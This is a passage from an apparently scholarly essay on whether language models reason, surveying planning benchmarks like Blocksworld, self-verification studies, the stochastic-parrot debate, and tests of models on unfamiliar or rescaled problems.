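The group's favourite test is Blocksworld, a toy world of coloured blocks on a table. *ARBOR* (2026) gives models the rules in plain words. A hand holds one block at a time. It can lift a block only if it is empty and nothing is on top of that block. It can put a held block on the table or on another block that has nothing on top.

Suppose an orange block sits on a red one, with a blue block beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on orange. Here are two candidate plans that a model might write, with a validator's verdict on each step:

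| Step | First candidate | Verdict | Second candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack orange from red | Allowed | Unstack orange from red | Allowed |
| 2 | Put down orange | Allowed | Put down orange | Allowed |
| 3 | Pick up red | Allowed | Pick up blue | Allowed |
| 4 | Stack red on blue | Allowed | Stack blue on orange | Allowed |
| 5 | Pick up blue | Fails: red is on it | Pick up red | Allowed |
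| 6 | Stack blue on orange | Not reached | Stack red on blue | Allowed; goal reached |

The validator tracks where every block is and checks each action against the rules. In the first round it stops at the fifth action, which is impossible because the blue block isn't clear. The controller adds the failed plan and this error to the prompt. The model's second plan builds the tower from the bottom up, and the validator accepts it.

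Each half of the goal is easy to achieve on its own, but the first plan makes the natural mistake of putting red on blue too early, which gets in the way of putting blue on orange. Handling such interactions is the part of planning that Kambhampati thinks models cannot do. The successful second round doesn't refute him, because the validator would accept a correct plan whether the model had worked out what the objection implied or had written another likely-looking sequence that happened to be right.

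### GPT-4 and o1

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), a study from Kambhampati's group, tested GPT models on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and 200 problems about moving packages by truck and aeroplane. The prompt stated all the rules, and a validator called VAL checked the plans. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans across the different kinds of problem could be carried out and reached the goal, though on Blocksworld about a third did. Of 50 people given Blocksworld problems, 39 found a valid plan.

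They then changed the words. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and an empty hand became "harmony". Another version used random strings of letters and digits. The rules stayed the same, so the change makes no difference to a planning program. Drew McDermott, whose advice about "G0034" Bender and Inie quote, had introduced this test to a planning competition in 1998 to find out whether programs relied on knowing the particular domain. With no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4's correct plans fell from 210 to one with the misleading words, and to none with the random strings.

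This is strong evidence that GPT-4 was relying on the words' usual associations. The human baseline covers only the ordinary version, and people might also do worse if they had to "feast" one object from another. But it's hard to believe they would drop from 78% to almost nothing.

The study also supports the constructive half of Kambhampati's position. For each kind of problem, the researchers took 50 that GPT-4 had failed and sent it VAL's error messages for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems and 35 of the package problems, but only five of those with misleading words. The researchers also gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planning program that repairs flawed plans. On Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 15.8 search steps when it started from nothing, 20.1 when it started from a random plan, and 8.9 when it started from GPT-4's plan. So even the wrong plans contained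 something useful, as one would expect from an approximate memory. On the problems with misleading words, starting from GPT-4's plans was no better than starting from nothing.

OpenAI's o1 did much better. These are the results on the 600 problems without a worked example, taken from the 2023 study and from *Planning in Strawberry Fields*:

| | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
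|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

Kambhampati's group, which had called earlier models approximate retrievers, accordingly called o1 an approximate reasoner. It guessed that OpenAI had trained o1 to make useful moves in a chain of thought. To find the new model's limits, the group tested o1-preview on 110 harder problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps. Working alone, the model got 23.6% right. In 100 cases where the researchers had made the goal impossible, it recognised this in 27 and wrote out a complete plan in 54.

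Adding verifiers raised the score on the hard Blocksworld problems from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds, and on a set of travel-planning problems from 10% to 65% within ten. The smaller o1-mini improved only from 0.9% to 10% on the hard Blocksworld problems, which illustrates that a verifier needs good guesses to choose from. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved every one of the original 600 problems in about an eighth of a second each, compared with 40 seconds for o1-preview.

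### Planning in 2025 and 2026

The original Blocksworld set is now too easy for the best models, and even some fairly small ones can handle the renamed version. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models consistently beat standard ones on both versions. One of them, QwQ-32B, did very well on both, though it usually needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed problem. Some other mid-sized open models still did badly on the renamed version.

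Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, since revised to include newer models. They generated 360 new problems from eight domains of a 2023 planning competition. The old Blocksworld problems had at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps, while some of the new ones have hundreds of blocks and need more than a thousand steps. The models had no tools, and VAL checked their plans afterwards. The researchers also ran winning planners from the competition, the strongest of which was Scorpion Maidu, for half an hour per problem.

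| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves is false of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, at least as a claim about what they can produce. Both still cost far more to run than planning programs, and their performance is uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while the planning program Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

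The group uses a renaming test to investigate whether the models succeed by retrieval. After renaming, GPT-5 succeeded about a quarter less often and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% less often. So names help, but Gemini's performance can't depend mainly on them.

Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini's chains of thought often identified a renamed puzzle from its structure alone. Gemini recognised Sokoban, for example, a game about pushing boxes, with every name replaced. A defender of the retrieval account could argue that it may then have recalled a known strategy. But Gemini identified the original puzzle in only four of the eight domains. In the other four it never named the puzzle, and after renaming it solved four fewer problems in one domain and one fewer in each of the other three.

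In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a program that would solve any problem in a given domain. The models sometimes did better when the description used meaningless symbols in place of phrases like "at dog kitchen". If models retrieved solutions through familiar words, removing those words shouldn't help.

Kambhampati still defends the retrieval account in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He accepts that reasoning models work, and places what they do "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, a view he bases partly on experiments with altered chains of thought. He argues that models improve at coding and mathematics because answers there can be checked,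 which gives developers a clear training signal. He thinks that most of the time the models probably haven't learned the underlying algorithm. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that people don't use Lean when they reason.

Bubeck's comparison is hard to assess while OpenAI keeps the raw chains of thought private. Kambhampati's account has also become harder to assess. In 2023, approximate retrieval implied that performance would collapse when a problem's wording changed, and it did. If the term now covers finding a strategy from a problem's structure, regardless of wording, and adapting it to a new case with hundreds of steps, then it includes much of what people do when they plan. Kambhampati would need to say which result the new version rules out. One candidate is continued success on much longer problems, since a model that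 had learned an algorithm should keep applying it as long as it has room to write.

### Whether a model can check its own answers

For many problems, it's easier to check an answer than to find one. Colouring a map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border. Many researchers therefore hoped that a model could improve its answers by criticising them, even if its first attempts were often wrong.

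Kambhampati thinks checking a plan is easier than producing one only for somebody who carries out the check. On his account, a language model retrieves a plausible verdict the same way it retrieves a plausible plan, so the amount of work a real check would take is irrelevant. How well the model judges plans depends on whether its training text contained similar corrections, and text on the web contains more answers than corrections of wrong answers.

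His group's experiments with GPT-4 mostly supported him. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. It solved 40 with a single attempt, 55 when it criticised its own plans for up to 15 rounds, and 88 when VAL did the checking. With self-criticism, 45 of its final plans were wrong, and it had approved 38 of them. This figure understates how well GPT-4 checked plans, because the loop stopped as soon as it approved one, and the wrong plans it had already rejected aren't counted. There must have been many rejections, since the average was 3.48 rounds per problem. Still, a user would have received 38 faulty plans marked as correct.

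*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the test to graph colouring and to a number puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. In nearly every domain self-criticism made the results worse, often because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and replaced them. Using a sound verifier instead improved the results. Most of that improvement remained when the researchers sent no feedback and repeated the original question until the verifier accepted an answer. This suggests that most of the improvement came from giving GPT-4 more chances to guess rather than from GPT-4 learning from its mistakes.

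The best evidence against Kambhampati comes from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, by Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary language model from 2024, on Blocksworld problems from the same benchmark. They prompted the model to go through the plan one action at a time, look up the action's conditions, check whether they held, and write down the resulting state. They judged each plan by a vote of five such checks. The model's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, compared with 91.5% with a real validator. When the words in the problems were renamed, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as with the validator.

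On a somewhat harder set, a single check with these detailed instructions raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. When the prompt omitted the rules and only asked the model to verify its plan by chain of thought, accuracy barely changed. GPT-4's earlier failures may therefore have had as much to do with how researchers asked it to check as with the nature of language models. A model that writes out each state and compares it with the rules follows the same procedure as VAL, but less reliably.

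Bohnet and colleagues also found that the most common remaining error was approving a wrong plan. About one final plan in ten was wrong on the original set, and without VAL nobody would know which. Kambhampati and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that one could train a model to verify plans without a guarantee of correctness. So the claim that models cannot improve by checking themselves is wrong for these problems, but it is true that their approval does not guarantee that a plan is correct.

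A model's plans are worth checking with VAL because they aren't guaranteed to be correct. But the lack of a guarantee is a poor reason to deny that the model reasons, since people's plans aren't guaranteed to be correct either. Eleven of the 50 people in the 2023 study got their plan wrong, and nobody would conclude from this that people retrieve plans instead of reasoning.

### Comparison with the parrot account

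Kambhampati and Bender both deny that the model itself reasons, and both describe its output as stitched together from training text. Bender's main argument concerns meaning, but Kambhampati could accept that a model understands what a block is and still say that it retrieves its plans.

Bender and Kambhampati also disagree about what the output is good for. For Bender, text recombined from good sources is still papier mâché. Kambhampati sees several uses for models, including proposing plans, translating them between formats and helping experts write the rules that verifiers apply. He objects to both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism, and thinks that using models only as translators wastes their ability to come up with ideas.

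His account also makes predictions that others can test without agreeing on a theory of meaning. If a model retrieves its plans, renaming the terms in a problem should ruin them, and self-criticism should not improve them. The first prediction held for GPT-4. The second held in most of the group's tests, though in one of them self-criticism raised GPT-4's Blocksworld score from 40 to 55. Both have since failed for other models in at least some experiments. Bender's claim that a model's words mean nothing was unaffected over the same period, mostly because no score on a planning problem could have counted against it.

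## Accounts on which pattern matching can itself be reasoning

Bender and Kambhampati both contrast reasoning with a simpler process, which is stitching words together in her account and retrieval in his. Other researchers doubt that the contrast is sharp. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) accepts that language models use patterns, but notes that almost any ability counts as pattern matching if patterns can be as abstract as one likes. The useful question is then which patterns a model has learned. People also learn regularities at every level, from the concrete to the very general, and there may be no point at which matching stops and abstraction starts.

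In this broad sense, a model that applied the rule behind the tiger syllogism would be both matching a pattern and drawing a valid inference. Critics usually reply that models learn shallower patterns. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites the finding that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A, which suggests that they stored an association rather than a relation that holds in both directions.

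### Simulated reasoning

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that imitating a reasoner can be a way of reasoning. A reasoning model writes the kind of steps a person might say aloud while working on a problem. It then takes this text as input, tests where the steps lead, and tries something else when they fail, so it can reach a conclusion it didn't start with. Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they think this ability can consist entirely in behaviour. Understanding and intention are useful, but on their account some reasoning doesn't require them.

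Kempt and Lavie point out that people often rely on methods they don't understand. Most of us learned to divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, and few could say why this works, but it would be odd to deny that somebody who gets the right answer this way has worked it out. Children learn much of their reasoning by copying others. They also compare simulated reasoning with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls fast thinking, or quick judgements from experience. Most people don't usually reason like Aristotle or Newton, so Kempt and Lavie consider it unfair to hold models to that standard.

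Kempt and Lavie don't claim that simulated reasoning is reliable. An early mistake can carry through to the answer, and misleading input easily disrupts a model's reasoning. Models also lack the common sense that would tell a person that a conclusion is absurd even when it follows logically. Kempt and Lavie attribute this brittleness to a lack of grounding.

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, whose 2024 article Kempt and Lavie discuss, think this lack rules out reasoning in the full sense. They argue that people have theories about what causes what and can use them to reject a claim as impossible even when the available data favour it, which a system that has only data can't do. Kempt and Lavie agree about the difference but draw the opposite conclusion. They accept that some people are excellent causal reasoners in ways that simulation won't reproduce, but argue that much everyday reasoning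 draws on experience and habit, and that models can already do a lot of it.

The definition itself is a bigger problem for Kempt and Lavie. Fast Downward, the planning program that solved all 600 Blocksworld problems, also explores possible steps, discards those that lead nowhere, and arrives at plans that nobody gave it. If this is reasoning, a great deal of ordinary software reasons, and the claim that models reason is less interesting than it sounds. If it isn't, because the program has no intellectual capacity of its own, they need to explain what gives a language model one. They can't appeal only to behaviour, because Fast Downward performs better than language models on these problems.

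They think the parrot metaphor suited early language models but should now be dropped. Unlike a parrot, a reasoning model can use its own intermediate text to correct itself. They also object that the metaphor treats models as worse than human speakers just because they are different. They worry that people who think of models as parrots will underestimate what models can do, and so be more exposed to the risks and less likely to demand regulation.

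This last reason concerns the metaphor's effects, not its accuracy, and Bender could answer that people who picture a mind face risks too. Kempt and Lavie also accept more of her account than their advice suggests. They agree that models have no grounding and don't understand their words in any demanding sense. They differ from her mainly in thinking that such a system can still reason.

### Soup on the stove and soup on the table

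Kempt and Lavie only suggest that ordinary human thinking resembles what models do. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this by giving people and models the same everyday questions. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, they had 142 participants, all recruited online. The June version of their paper covers 25 language models, and a later revision covers 46.

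Each question describes a small event and leaves a blank to fill with one of two options. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the options are that the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". In another, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, so the right answer is "colder". There are 11 types of question, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

People averaged 71%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averaged 90%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 87%. The model whose results best matched people's in the June version was neither of these but Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller open model from Google. Here are some of the results for it and for people:

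| Situation | Example | People | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action changes something | Soup on the stove; Ali turns on the stove | 93% | 0.78 |
| The action makes no difference | Soup on the table; Ali turns on the stove | 77% | 0.46 |
| Compass direction, distant place | Milwaukee is north of Ali | 61% | 0.44 |
| Compass direction, nearby object | The painting is north of Ali | 50% | 0.39 |
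| In front or behind, distant place | Milwaukee is in front of Ali | 75% | 0.55 |
| In front or behind, nearby object | The painting is in front of Ali | 68% | 0.49 |

Gemma's figures measure, on a rescaled range, how strongly the model preferred the right option to the wrong one. They are not accuracies, so only their order can be compared with that of the human figures. The order is very similar, with a correlation of 0.84 across the types of question. The match was looser on individual questions, where Gemma's preferences explained 28% of the variation in human accuracy.

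When Studdiford and Lupyan repeated questions to a second group, people tended to make the same mistakes again, so the errors weren't just lapses of attention. The direction of a question mattered too. When people were told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, they could usually work out that it had been on the table. But when they were told that the soup was on the table, most of them said it would get warmer after Ali turned on the stove.

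Studdiford and Lupyan contrast two explanations. If people had an abstract model of the situation, in which "north of" means the same thing whatever it relates, then changing a city to a painting should make no difference. The change should matter if people match the whole scene to familiar ones, because "Chicago" brings to mind a map, on which north stays fixed when Ali turns round, while "painting" brings to mind a room, where people rarely think about north.

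This explanation fits the compass questions but not the ones about front and behind. People normally use "in front of" for nearby things, so they should find the painting easier than Milwaukee. Studdiford and Lupyan write in their discussion that they did, but the averages in their results are 68% for nearby objects and 75% for distant ones. Perhaps distant places were easier for some unrelated reason, but even then the proposed associations wouldn't explain the whole pattern.

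The soup example has other possible explanations. A reader who reads about soup and then about a stove may assume that the writer mentioned the stove for a reason. That reader would be mistaken about what the writer meant, but could still know how stoves work. Studdiford and Lupyan mention a related theory, on which people have abstract models of the world but limited time and memory to apply them. It is hard to tell from an average whether people lack a rule or have it and don't use it.

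### Content and structure inside Gemma

Researchers can intervene inside a model in ways they can't with a person, so Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the parts of Gemma 2 27B that determined its answers. They focused on attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. (They sometimes call these heads neurons, a word that usually refers to something smaller.) They switched off the model's 1,472 heads one at a time, measured how much its preference between the two answers changed, and selected the most influential heads.

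They then ran the model on an altered question and copied the activity of those heads into a run on the original. Some alterations changed only the content, such as replacing "painting" with "statue", which leaves the answer the same. Others changed the structure, such as replacing "north" with "south", which reverses the answer. If the heads mostly tracked structure, copying from questions with altered structure should disturb the model more. But copying from questions with altered content disturbed it more in all 11 types of question.

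Studdiford and Lupyan take this as evidence of pattern matching. It is good evidence that these heads are very sensitive to content. But the comparison shows only which of two effects is larger, and a head can carry both kinds of information. The heads are also only part of the network, and the revised version distinguishes heads sensitive to content from heads sensitive to abstraction.

To test whether these findings apply to people, the researchers wrote 96 new questions based on six scenarios. Within a scenario, only one word varied and the right answer stayed the same. In one scenario, the activity of the influential heads predicted that people would do fairly well when the food on the table was stew, about as well as chance when it was rice, and worse than chance when it was broth. The logic of the question gives no reason to expect these differences. In a new group of 175 people, accuracy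 did vary with the word. A statistical model that used the scenario and the activity of seven heads explained about 66% of the variation in accuracy on questions that weren't used to fit it.

Much of that could come from some scenarios being harder than others. After Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for scenario difficulty, how common the word sequences were and Gemma's own answers, the heads explained a further 7% of the variation. This is modest but interesting, because the frequency of the word sequences can't account for it. On the original questions, however, the influential heads didn't predict human accuracy significantly better than randomly chosen heads. So the likeness to people may be spread through the network and have little to do with the mechanism that determines its answers.

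### The most accurate models

Studdiford and Lupyan found that larger models with more elaborate training got more questions right, but their answers were no more like people's. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 beat people by 19 and 16 percentage points, but neither matched human answers most closely. In the revised version, Gemma 4 12B, an even smaller model, takes Gemma 3's place in the comparison.

The argument for shared pattern matching rests on shared errors. If being misled by broth and stew is a sign that a system responds to content, then being misled less often is some evidence that it responds to content less. The most accurate models may have acquired more abstract rules, or they may have learned a finer set of patterns, with separate ones for soup on stoves and soup on tables. Studdiford and Lupyan didn't examine the attention heads of DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2, so their results don't distinguish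 between these explanations. A simple first test would be to give GPT-5.2 and its successors the 96 questions and see whether their accuracy still depends on the word.

DeepSeek-R1 tended to write longer chains of thought for questions that people got wrong more often, even after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for question type and Gemma's preferences. This could mean that the same things confuse R1 and people, or only that some questions need more work from any person or model.

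R1 could also write out steps before it answered, whereas Gemma's score came from its immediate preference between two words. People could take their time, but many probably answered on their first impression. The study may therefore have compared quick human answers with quick model answers. That would support Kempt and Lavie's comparison with fast thinking, but it would be much weaker evidence of what people or models do when working through a proof.

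### Bubeck's comparison with people

Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck whether software such as Lean had helped OpenAI's model with its proof for the unit distance problem, an open question in mathematics that the model solved in May 2026. Bubeck found the question almost nonsensical, since people reason without Lean, and said the model reasons "like a human would". He added that OpenAI had released the chain of thought for anyone to inspect. OpenAI actually released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

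He has put the comparison differently before. In March 2025 he debated Bender at the Computer History Museum in California. According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), he said that language models are intelligent but not in the same way as humans. Asked whether they understand, he answered that they are both parrot and spark, that understanding is a continuum, and that the balance is shifting. "Spark" refers to a 2023 paper, of which he was lead author, that claimed to see sparks of general intelligence in a language model. Models changed a good deal between the two statements, so he may have changed his mind. He could also believe that a model's written steps resemble a mathematician's even though the underlying process is unlike anything in a brain.

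Bubeck is right that reasoning doesn't require a proof assistant such as Lean. Mathematicians reasoned for more than two thousand years without one, and a definition that excluded them would be useless. This counters the view that relying on an outside checker separates reasoning from guessing. It doesn't show that the model reasons, because a lucky guesser doesn't use a proof assistant either. Colleagues and referees also check mathematicians' proofs and sometimes find that they fail. Bubeck predicted in the debate that people won't accept a mathematical breakthrough from a model until they fully grasp it.

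He also told the debate audience that benchmarks don't reveal understanding, and that it should be judged by interacting with a system and probing how deep it can go. Bender maintained that the person talking to a chatbot supplies the meaning. Probing is a better test than she allows if someone can check the answers to the follow-up questions, since a charitable reading can't make a wrong value for an integral correct. It is a poor test if the only evidence is that the conversation felt intelligent.

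More recently Bubeck has said that he finds it more productive to discuss what models can do than how they do it. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that reasoning models work, but she wants right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them outside fields where checking is easy. If we have checked a proof line by line, we may not care how the model found it. But when a model recommends a treatment for an unusual patient, the only evidence in advance may be its record on similar cases, and how far that record applies to the new patient depends on how the model reached its earlier answers.

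### The appearance of inference

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that an LLM's output resembles human reasoning but its process does not. They focus on abduction, the step from an observation to a possible cause. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may suppose that it rained, though a sprinkler could have done it. In inference to the best explanation, the reasoner also compares several hypotheses and tentatively accepts the one that would, if true, best explain the evidence. The conclusion can be wrong even when the reasoning is good. The argument "rain makes the lawn wet, the lawn is wet, so it rained" would be invalid as a deduction.

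Floridi and colleagues give the example of a driver who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. A model might reply that cold weakens batteries and thickens oil, and conclude that, based on the driver's description, the battery is the most likely cause. The reply sounds like a mechanic weighing hypotheses, even though the driver has given almost no description. Floridi and colleagues think the model ends this way because people who write such explanations usually do.

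Some philosophers regard inference to the best explanation as an informal version of Bayes' theorem, which relates a hypothesis h to evidence e:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a weak battery stops a car from starting on eight cold mornings in ten, thick oil does so on four in ten, and weak batteries are twice as common as thick oil. When a car doesn't start on a cold morning, the battery is then four times as likely as the oil to be the cause. A pretrained language model instead estimates how likely the word "battery" is to come next in a given text. The two estimates will agree if people mention batteries about as often as batteries are to blame, but will differ where a popular explanation is false.

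For this reason, Floridi and colleagues say that a model has no regard for truth. It can propose hypotheses, but it doesn't test them against the world without outside help. They also think models offer explanations too readily, when a careful person would ask for more information. In another example, Alice finds Bob unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model suggests that he slipped on the coffee, a familiar story, or fainted and dropped it, and it favours the slip. That guess could be dangerous if Bob is diabetic. Floridi and colleagues still recommend using models to generate hypotheses for people to examine, which is close to the role Kambhampati gives models in planning.

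These dialogues illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it, because Floridi and colleagues made up the answers. They also concede that a Bayesian network, a program that calculates probabilities from a diagram of causes and effects, effectively performs inference to the best explanation when it finds the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms. This weakens their case, because such a network has no more understanding of illness, or concern for truth, than a language model does. So being statistical or indifferent to truth can't disqualify the language model. The difference would have to be that the Bayesian network compares hypotheses and the language model only writes as if it had, and nobody can establish what the model computes internally by reading its answers.

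They consider the objection that models sometimes outperform people, and reply that a model may have seen many examples of the task, like a student who has practised on past papers and fails when the format changes. This hypothesis is reasonable, and it predicts that small changes to a task will ruin performance. In planning tasks, renaming everything ruined GPT-4's performance but hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so the hypothesis can't explain every success. They also say that a reasoning model such as GPT-5.1 still works by completing tokens, but that could be true whether or not the tokens record a comparison of hypotheses.

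### Whether "humans do it too" shows that models reason

Defenders of language models often respond to reports of silly errors by saying that people make them too. Studdiford and Lupyan give the most careful version of this reply. They reject critics' inference from content-dependent errors to the conclusion that models don't really reason. People make very similar errors, they argue, so the same inference would lead to the dubious conclusion that people don't really reason either.

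This rebuttal works, because if a kind of error is compatible with reasoning in people, it can't by itself prove that models don't reason. But the rebuttal gives no evidence that they do. Tossing a coin would also answer the painting question correctly half the time, as people did, without any reasoning.

One could also accept a weaker form of the conclusion that Studdiford and Lupyan find dubious. Perhaps people can reason but often don't, and are especially unlikely to when answering an online questionnaire about soup. Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking suggests something like this. The study would then show that models share our habits of quick judgement, but leave open whether they share our ability to override them.

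Similar errors can also have different causes. Models learn from text that people wrote, so even on Bender's account, some human mistakes should appear in their answers. Studdiford and Lupyan's checks on word frequency and on the predictions of the much older GPT-2 make it unlikely that simple copying of word sequences explains the match, but they don't rule out subtler forms of imitation.

A better comparison would look at what happens after the error. Lupyan found in 2013 that people who can correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones sometimes judge 798 to be odd, and that many who get it right still call it "less even" than 400. Their quick judgement responds to how the number looks, but they also know the rule and can apply it if asked to look at the last digit. We say that they can reason about even numbers because they can apply the rule, and the slip over 798 doesn't count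 for or against that. By the same standard, Gemma's trouble with broth doesn't show whether it can reason about stoves. We would need to know whether a model has a rule that it can apply when the content is strange or misleading.

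## How well models handle problems unlike their training data

One way to test whether a model has learned a rule is to take a problem it can solve and change the wording, setting or size, so that the rule still applies but the problem is unfamiliar. Similarly, asking a child to add two numbers they haven't practised, such as 68 and 57, can show whether they know how to carry or have only memorised a list of sums.

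If models retrieve answers by loose resemblance to training text, as Kambhampati thinks, their accuracy should fall as problems become less like that text, even when the logic stays the same. Bender's claim that models stitch words together haphazardly implies a similar drop. If a model has learned an abstract rule, its accuracy should hold wherever the rule applies. Kempt and Lavie, who think simulated reasoning is real but brittle, would expect accuracy to hold in some cases and fall in others.

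A test that alters a familiar problem is fair only if the change makes the problem no harder for somebody who knows the rule. This is difficult to arrange, because people also make more mistakes in unfamiliar settings. A small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has learned the rule, while a collapse is much harder to explain if it has.

### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

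The best-known early test of this kind is *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu and co-authors (2023), which Melanie Mitchell describes in her essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?* GPT-4 was very good at predicting what short Python programs would print. Python counts from zero, so in the list "orange", "banana", "apple", item 1 is "banana". The researchers then told GPT-4 about an invented language, ThonPy, which is identical except that it counts from one, so item 1 is "orange". A programmer could adapt easily, but GPT-4's accuracy was much lower. It also did much worse at judging whether chess moves were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped places.

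Asking for a chain of thought did not close these gaps. Still, GPT-4 often did better than chance on the changed tasks, and Wu and co-authors concluded that memorisation and reasoning "can co-exist in a continuum".

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and co-authors at Apple tested models on altered school mathematics problems in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned the problems into templates so that a program could change the names and numbers, and in one version they added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

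Those models are now several generations old. A recent equivalent of the ThonPy test is *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), which tests models on a world where force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so a cart stops as soon as nobody pushes it. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three trials out of five, GPT-5.5 passed two and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five trials, but failed three because its list of physical rules was bloated, repetitive or badly connected.

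Fifteen trials are too few to rank the models, but GPT-5.5's answers suggest that it can work out what follows from a law that is false in the real world. However, Aristotle held something close to this law, and people have written about its consequences for centuries, so the training data may contain similar reasoning.

Current models still get many trick questions wrong. *BrainBench* (2026) sorts these questions by the kind of trick. On questions with irrelevant details, like the one about kiwis, models averaged 70%, with GPT-4o mini at 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 93%. On questions that depend on an unstated physical constraint, the average was 40%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73%. Newer models weren't always better. On questions about negation and exceptions, the older GPT-4o mini had the highest score, 73%, and GPT-5.4 with extended thinking had the lowest, 47%.

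There is no general answer to whether current models can still solve a problem when its surface details change. In planning, renaming every object barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance, though it had severely reduced GPT-4's.

### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) changed the size of the problem instead of its wording. They chose puzzles whose rules fit in a prompt and whose difficulty they could raise gradually, and used a simulator to check every move.

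| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where reasoning models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers by sliding and jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | 11 when n is 3 | 3 pairs |
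| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks | Depends on the arrangement | About 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

The Tower of Hanoi can be solved by a short procedure. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A person who understands this procedure can in principle solve the puzzle for any number of disks.

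The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Where possible, Shojaee and colleagues compared each reasoning model with a matching standard model that did not write a long chain of thought. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored about zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write shorter chains of thought, though most were well below their output limit.

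Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models failed at about the same sizes as before. This is the most damaging result in the paper, because the models' failure can't be explained by not knowing how to solve the puzzles. Tal Linzen of New York University, whose laboratory has published similar findings, told Quanta Magazine that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call this reasoning.

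Adding disks also made Claude 3.7 go wrong earlier. With 10 disks, it made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with 12 it made a mistake before move 50. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire shortest solution for 10, so a model following the algorithm would have written the same opening moves both times.

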